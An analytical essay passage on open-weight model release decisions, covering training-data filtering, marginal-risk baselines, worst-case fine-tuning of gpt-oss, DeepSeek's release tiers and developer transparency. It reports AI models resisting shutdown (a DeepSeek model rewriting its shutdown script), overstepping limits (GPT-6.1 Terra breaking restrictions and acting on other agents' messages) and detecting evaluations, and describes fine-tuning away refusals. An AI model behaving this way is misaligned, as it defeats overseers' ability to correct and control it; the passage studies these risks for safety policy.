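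O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little danger, because anyone could use the search tool without the model. That seems too optimistic for today's models, because a strong model can explain a technical paper to someone who could not have understood it alone, and can point out which of 50 search results matters.

For hosted models, this weakness could be useful. A provider could filter material out of the training data and keep it in a database that only vetted users can search. All users would share the same weights, and the provider would not have to rely on refusals to keep the material from unvetted users.

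The study is good evidence that filtering can work, but its models were tiny by current standards, and knowing facts about biology is only a small part of making a weapon. At the time, some large developers had said they filtered their data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

In October 2026, Moonshot published a before-and-after comparison for hacking instead of biology, on a model about 400 times larger. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

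Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code supplied by the model. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for the older K3.

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about one-sixth, leaving the score at 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might slow some attackers down. But 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download and run without supervision.

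Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not that it would make the model harmless, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of an existing open-weight model to below it. Moonshot may also have been thinking of the Chinese government, which had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

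The removal also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations check their own software, especially old programs that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also somewhat worse at helping these organizations decide which flaws are urgent.

Later tests by AISI confirm that K3.1 Pro is very good at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anyone could now download a model that performed about as well on these tests as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to approved organizations five months earlier.

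Filtering probably did less for Kimi than for O'Brien and colleagues' models because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A security flaw is usually a programming mistake, and a model that can find and fix mistakes already has much of what it needs to exploit them. Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers. Some dangerous biology depends more on specific facts, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Those facts are in a limited number of documents, and a model can't easily work them out from everything else it has learned.

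K3 may be an accidental example of filtering. It was good at general programming but much weaker at hacking. In tests that NIST published, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain K3's weakness, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude Fable's outputs would contain little about hacking. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the missing material held the model back for only a few months, since K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking even though Moonshot had deliberately removed security data.

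Moonshot's experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work if a developer did it from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had learned about security was probably still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning. They also tested whether models knew certain facts, while Moonshot tested whether its model could complete a practical task. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the methods rather than the subject matter.

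General skill may matter more in biology than the 2025 results suggest, since Anthropic's models did well on the virus-shell test without explicit training for it. If large models can work out dangerous biology from ordinary science, a filter that removes only the dangerous documents will protect less as models improve. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is too weak to settle this question. A developer would have to train a frontier model twice, with and without the filter, and test both on practical biology.

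## Deciding whether a model's weights are safe to publish

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to judge the danger before publishing. Estimating all the harm a model might do is extremely hard. Most developers ask the easier question of how much risk the model would add, given what people can already do with other models and tools. Researchers call this added risk marginal risk. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about what a developer should compare its model with, and whether a small added risk is always acceptable.

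### Marginal risk and its baselines

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. For a single kind of misuse, it is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the weights published − risk in the baseline.

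The baseline for judging a release is the situation without it. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds almost no risk, but one that helps a novice with the laboratory steps Wikipedia leaves out could add a lot.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
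3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. Open-weight image models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune a model on a particular person and many models ran on a phone. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws.

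The second judgment was reasonable in early 2024, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Both assumptions look weaker now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI systems from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research center GovAI, lists other options, such as human performance or the company's own previous model. K3.1 Pro adds a great deal of hacking ability compared with the technology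 of 2023, but it seems to add almost none compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own exploit test.

### Similar models are already available

The usual case for publishing a model's weights has three parts:

1. Models with similar abilities are already available.
2. Publishing this one would therefore add little risk.
3. A release that adds little risk may go ahead.

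Whether the first claim is true depends on who can use the existing models and with what safeguards. A hosted model's provider can filter requests and close accounts. An open-weight model with Claude Fable's abilities would therefore add a lot of risk for as long as Fable's classifiers kept blocking attackers, because they could remove the open model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, since attackers can get around their safeguards too. The fair comparison is between what attackers can do with the hosted model despite its safeguards and what they can do with the open one after removing its safeguards. The first claim is easier to defend when the existing model is also open-weight.

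The second claim doesn't follow from similar test scores alone. If a new model matched Kimi K3 on every hacking test but was small enough to run on a laptop, far more people could use it for attacks. A model with similar scores might also be easier to fine-tune, or make fewer mistakes that only an expert would notice.

The skill needed to modify a large model offers little protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

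The third claim is a value judgment. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle that judgment because it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover risks nobody has thought of. The judgment also depends on how much risk there was to begin with.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model dangerous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to answer two questions. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second,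 about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a worst-case fine-tuning test, which means training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field before release, to see what someone could do by misusing it. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

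They first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data, including a new dataset for its weakest skill, debugging laboratory procedures. They had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

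They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The table shows how gpt-oss did.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
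| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

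SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web browsing.

The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding web search, but the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and searching rarely helped with them. Most hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code on his own computers, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

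OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The evidence on marginal risk is fairly strong, because the comparison was biased against gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for biology but did not do the same to rival models, so their scores understate their worst-case abilities. The comparison with o3 is less informative. Attackers could not use the version of o3 that never refused, so similar scores don't show that they already had the same help.

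The conclusion about absolute risk is less secure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools, little specialist data and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. If general weaknesses caused most of the model's failures at hacking, better software around the model might fix some of those weaknesses, and people can build it years after the release.

OpenAI's first question has also become much harder for a new model to pass. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both fields, including Luna, the smallest. An open-weight model with Luna's abilities would cross OpenAI's threshold no matter what other developers had already published.

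### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, based its decision to release the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly on marginal risk. It explained the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on July 31, 2026.

The company's internal tests measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge. Other tests covered a broad range of harmful requests, including some in which the models could use tools. A third set used text, images and audio in 17 languages and paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looked similar. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

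Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

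Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company said that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or how easily it can be customized or accessed, could make existing harmful abilities easier to use. Models with similar scores may not pose similar risks. For example, a model that accepts photographs might help someone who can't describe a failed experiment in words, even if it has no more biological knowledge than its rivals.

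Comparing Inkling with existing open-weight models doesn't address the risk those models pose. If they are too dangerous to publish, so is a model with similar risks. Thinking Machines treats the state of society's defenses as a separate condition for releasing powerful models. It wants to widen access in stages, from a monitored API to hosted fine-tuning to access for vetted defenders, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. A developer following this approach could withhold a model's weights now and publish them later, once society's defenses had improved enough.

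### Ten small steps from 40 to 70

Suppose experts put the risk of some kind of misuse at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 points. Each new model is slightly more capable than the last and adds the full 3 points. After ten releases, the risk is

40 + 10 × 3 = 70.

Every developer followed the rule. The tenth developer's contribution looked small because it compared its model with a world in which the risk was already 67.

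Many AI developers rely on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing technology already poses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the baseline for this comparison shifts, which can hide a rise in total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a condition for new ones, calling them "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Most mature safety-critical industries instead use a stable baseline and check whether a system meets criteria set in advance. Wallace and colleagues raised the problem themselves and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

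Measurement error makes this problem worse because it can hide small increases in danger. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide. With margins like these, a developer could honestly report that its model was no different from existing ones when it was really 3 points more dangerous. If the next nine developers did the same, the increases could add up.

The objection applies when each model is slightly more capable than the last, which is what competing developers usually aim for. The risk then climbs with each release. If ten developers instead publish equally capable models, the first may add 3 points and the other nine very little, because an attacker who has one gains little from a second.

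Some companies have also tied their safeguards to those of their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one such clause for making a company's risk tolerance depend on other companies. Such clauses could lead companies to lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful developer.

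A fixed red line stops the climb. If the developers agree that the risk must never exceed 55, they can make five releases (40 + 5 × 3 = 55) but must postpone the sixth, which would bring the total to 58.

The red line has drawbacks. The sixth developer's model adds no more risk than the first one's did, but only the sixth developer has to withhold its weights, which gives every developer a reason to publish early. Society also loses whatever good the sixth model would have done. And the line requires an estimate of total risk, which is harder to measure than the difference in risk between two models, because no one has a reliable numerical scale for dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

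The most serious difficulty is that a developer may ignore the red line. If a rival publishes the sixth model anyway, the risk rises to 58, and the developer that waited has given up the benefits of publishing without preventing the increase. The argument from marginal risk then applies again, because the waiting developer's model would now add little risk. A red line therefore works much better if it binds every developer that could cross it.

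Defenders can also lower the total risk, leaving more room below the line. If better security lowers the risk by 2 points after each release, ten releases bring the total only to 40 + 10 × (3 − 2) = 50. This is a good reason to judge a release partly by what defenders have done since the previous one.

Tse and colleagues argue that the capability limit should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's filters and account controls reduce the risk. An ability that a provider could safely offer behind classifiers may be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model.

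### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a policy on December 3, 2026 that uses both comparisons and red lines. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company remains committed to open weights but now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each model a separate tier in each area, so the model's overall ranking doesn't matter.

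The conditions below come mostly from Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed account in Chinese.

| Tier | Level in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | DeepSeek analyzes the red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets approval from its ethics committee |
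| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | The analysis documents a safety margin below the red line; otherwise DeepSeek may not publish |

DeepSeek also tests every open-weight candidate without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, so testing only the hosted service would have greatly understated how often the downloaded model might do this. The result is also relevant to loss of control, which Tse and colleagues' framework leaves out because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

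The L3 rule reverses the burden of proof for the most capable models. DeepSeek needs evidence that a model is safe before it can publish the weights, and a lack of evidence of danger isn't enough.

The lower tiers are still open to the boiling-frog objection. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading hosted model scores 80. A new model scoring 82 is in L3. A year later, the strongest open-weight model scores 85 and the leading hosted model scores 95. The model that scored 82 is now in L1, although its ability to attack a given system hasn't changed. DeepSeek can even raise the reference point itself, because an L2 model it publishes may become the strongest open-weight model.

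Two other parts of the policy could limit this. DeepSeek says it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and Cheng reports that the company records each model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. But the red-line analysis, which is the most useful check, begins at L2, so an L1 model can be released without it. Requiring that analysis for every model with serious hacking or biological abilities would fix most of this problem.

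DeepSeek's employees will make these decisions. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. The first test of DeepSeek's promises will be a model that it places in L3 but badly wants to publish.

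### What a lag of four to seven months allows

Withholding weights does little good if someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated how soon that happens in cybersecurity by comparing the release dates of the leading open-weight models with those of closed models that performed about as well.

One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for people with some technical background to suitable for specialists with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

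The other part used simulated networks. In the main one, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even at its release.

From these results, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate rests on two open-weight models and covers only hacking. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The estimate is similar to the gap in general capability, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at four to eight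 months based on outside data.

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so on the networks where the two models performed comparably, that lag was within AISI's estimated range.

Withholding the weights of a leading closed model therefore seems to give defenders a few extra months, and trusted access programs are meant to help them use that time.

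Withholding a model's weights often gains less time for a developer of open-weight models, because the delay depends on its lead over the next open-weight developer. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, attackers could still have used V4.1-Flash to write exploits. Withholding it might have gained more time against long attacks on networks, where no earlier open-weight model had matched Mythos 5.

The lag also depends on what developers choose to do. Each one can correctly argue that somebody else will publish a similar model within months. That would no longer be true if all the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, so coordination could delay the spread of a dangerous capability for much longer than any single company can.

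### Policy proposals in the United States and China

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government can't control their release by regulating American companies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks the United States should compete. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards, and that federal agencies favor these models when they need one they can customize or host themselves. He also wants the leading closed developers to sell the right to distill their models.

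Hedlin argues that American researchers could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The two countries might also reach an agreement more easily if both had open-weight models to restrict. These are good reasons to fund the research. But a safer American model wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a less safe Chinese one. It would mostly help legitimate users who now depend on Chinese models, unless Chinese developers adopted the safeguards too.

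Others are more worried about that dependence. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls them a serious and growing threat to US national security. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models and that removing them later would take years. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Such a ban could reduce the risk that important systems depend on a foreign supplier, but it would not stop attackers from using the models.

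Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An order like the one against Fable 5 could stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. The US government would also have little direct control over weights a Chinese company trained and published in China.

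Other proposals would set common rules for release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want developers to open models in tiers, according to demonstrated safety. In Tse and colleagues' version, developers may publish models in a green zone, but should restrict or stage the release of those in a yellow zone and suspend the release of those in a red zone. As an example of staging, they cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and the API, and became downloadable only after safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders some time and lets the developer stop if a test goes badly. But without a rule about which results should stop a release, staging may only delay one that the developer has already decided on.

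The Chinese government could do more than any of these proposals to limit the spread of powerful weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that the government's support had played a substantial role in the growth of open-weight models but wasn't guaranteed to continue. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals.

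Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead the Chinese government to impose restrictions, because it already monitors the internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons is more likely to do so. Even then, officials might still allow open releases but require filtered training data or other safeguards. They may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, giving China time to react, though that time would shrink as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

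Companies may restrict access to their models' weights before the government does. Webster thinks Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, since it sells cloud services and can profit from hosting its own models. Alibaba went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8-Max but has not so far published those of Qwen4-Max.

In August, Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. Three months later, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government allowed the release, even though it had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

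## What developers disclose, and about which version

Developers decide separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to publish information about the model. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot has kept the model's training data private. OpenAI has published dozens of test results for GPT-6 Astra, although nobody outside the company can download it. Openness, in this sense, is access to a model's weights, while transparency is access to information about how the developer built, tested and distributed the model.

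A researcher who has a model's weights can answer some questions by running the model, such as how often it refuses requests. But she can't learn from the weights how much electricity the training used, which books the model learned from, or how many people ask it for medical advice, so she depends on the developer for that information.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group of university researchers has scored developers on transparency since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator has a definition and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor, computing and energy. The rest cover the model and its release, and what happens once people use it.

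The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and seven of the 13 did. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves. AI agents helped them search, and the researchers checked what the agents found.

The average score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and how people use their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, even though a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill they measure.

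The five companies whose flagship had open weights averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the other eight, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. But this lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged 30, less than the closed developers.

IBM's score may have more to do with its customers than with its open weights. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which often need to know where a model's data came from before they can use it. Writer, which also sells to businesses, finished in the top three as well, even though its flagship model is closed.

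The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers changed many indicators and added new companies, and in 2024 every company they scored had filed its own report. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its flagship model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Index scores one flagship model per company, which is a sensible way to compare companies but a poor guide to their other products. Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of many models but isn't among the five open developers, because the Index classifies a company by its flagship. OpenAI's score doesn't cover any of the seven general-purpose models the company released in the autumn of 2026. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting.

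### What later releases leave out

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, tested whether developers that document one model well document its successor at least as well. They scored 41 entries from 17 model families, all with downloadable weights, on the 24 indicators from the 2025 Index that concern pre-training. An entry is a single release or a group of variants that share documentation.

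Twenty-seven entries were classed as open-weight only. The other 14 also came with training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it. The open-weight-only entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, which is very low for models that anyone can download, and the others averaged 16.07. Much of that gap follows from the definitions, since publishing code and data earns points.

Islam and Zaman then compared each release in ten families with the one before it. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

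| Family | Developer | Scores out of 24, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 10, 6, 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Phi | Microsoft | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 15, 17, 17 |

There is no sign that disclosure improves as a family grows, but eleven falls and six rises don't prove a general decline either. A fair coin tossed 17 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, and the sample isn't an exhaustive list of models.

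All 41 entries described the stages of training, and 37 gave the size of the dataset. Only two adequately reported the computing used for the final training run, and only two broke the data down by language. Several developers published partial figures, such as hours of processor time, without enough detail to earn the point.

The total score can also hide what a developer has stopped disclosing. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and each one's share, but its later reports describe the data only broadly. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2 because Meta explained its data processing better, but it lost points for disclosing the mix of languages and whether Meta had trained on user data. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for computing.

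Islam and Zaman counted an older document only if the developer had stated that it still applied, so a developer could lose a point without withdrawing anything, just by not repeating an earlier disclosure. This rule is strict but right, because someone who reads the list of sources for the first Llama has no good reason to assume that Meta used the same ones two generations later. Developers could fix the problem with almost no effort by listing which parts of the earlier report still hold.

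The AI model GPT-5.6 did the initial scoring, and both researchers then checked every entry. The second researcher could see the existing scores, so the two checks weren't independent, and a few of the 66 gains and losses could be wrong.

### Apertus 1.5, a family documented at every stage

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models with nearly complete documentation. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing center. They published the weights of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data, code, training recipes and a charter of principles that guide the models' behavior.

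They also published the weights from each stage of post-training. The list shows that the 8-billion-parameter model had a final stage of training on the charter, which the 70-billion-parameter model did not have. If the small model refuses a request that the large one answers, a user can give the same request to each earlier version of the small model to find the stage at which the refusals began.

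OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the training of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as using "similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the training involved a shared base model, distillation from Astra, or two separate training runs.

Apertus's ancestry is also explicit. The 1.0 models learned from 15 trillion tokens, and the team made version 1.5 by training the same weights further, on about 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. That is enough to estimate the computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for the large model

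6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations,

not counting post-training. An outsider can do this sum for Apertus in a minute but can't do it for any model whose size and dataset are secret.

Openness on this scale has drawbacks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in ability. They trained only on openly available data, left out material with restrictive licenses, and removed pages whose owners had since opted out of AI training. A company that trains on licensed books or its customers' conversations can't publish them, and would help its rivals if it did. But commercial secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not disclosing which base model a product came from, which Apertus's developers did with one diagram.

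### How OpenAI documents a family

Developers of hosted models make most of their disclosures in system cards. OpenAI publishes system cards in several forms and lists them together on its *Deployment safety* page.

A full card covers one model or several that launch together. GPT-6 Astra had its own card. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna into one card and did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November.

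An addendum reports on a new model and relies on an older card for the rest. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI wrote that the safety mitigations were "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card and supplied updated results on its basic safety tests. A reader can't tell from "largely" which protections had changed. Other addenda go much further, such as the one for OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, which has its own tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. So the label "addendum" doesn't indicate how thoroughly OpenAI tested a model.

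On October 26, OpenAI also documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to Astra's card. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, highlighted the addendum's less flattering results. Terra used unauthorized methods to break restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs. In 13.75% of cases, it took unauthorized actions after reading messages from other AI agents. OpenAI's researchers also found evidence that the model detected that it was being tested. These figures come from simulations, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. But readers of only the main card, in which OpenAI calls Astra stronger than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, would not have expected them.

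OpenAI also publishes updates for models that people are already using. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August, it said it had run the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and the capability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit. Both choices make sense, but they leave customers who use the highest setting without a safety result for it.

GPT-6 Luna shows how scattered the documentation of one model can become. By the end of October, a reader who wanted everything OpenAI had published about its safety needed at least five pieces of text:

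- an appendix to Astra's card, with Luna's first results
- the main text of Astra's card, which explains the tests
- the GPT-5.6 card, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their predecessors and referred readers there for the details
- the October 7 update, in which OpenAI reported new tests of Sol and Luna
- another addendum for Luna, dated October 29

Developers also revise the cards after publishing them. OpenAI logged six revisions to Astra's card in the first four weeks. It removed a chart that had caused confusion, replaced some of the alignment tests with newer versions, and corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. Keeping a public log of such changes is good practice. Because the card changes, anyone who quotes it should give the date of the version they used.

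Length is a problem as well. A customer could easily have missed the one paragraph about Fable 5's hidden limits.

OpenAI's public account of its safeguards for Sol and Luna summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold them. But OpenAI's leaders relied on the full report when they concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders can't check whether the report justified that conclusion.

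### What a reader can infer about an untested model

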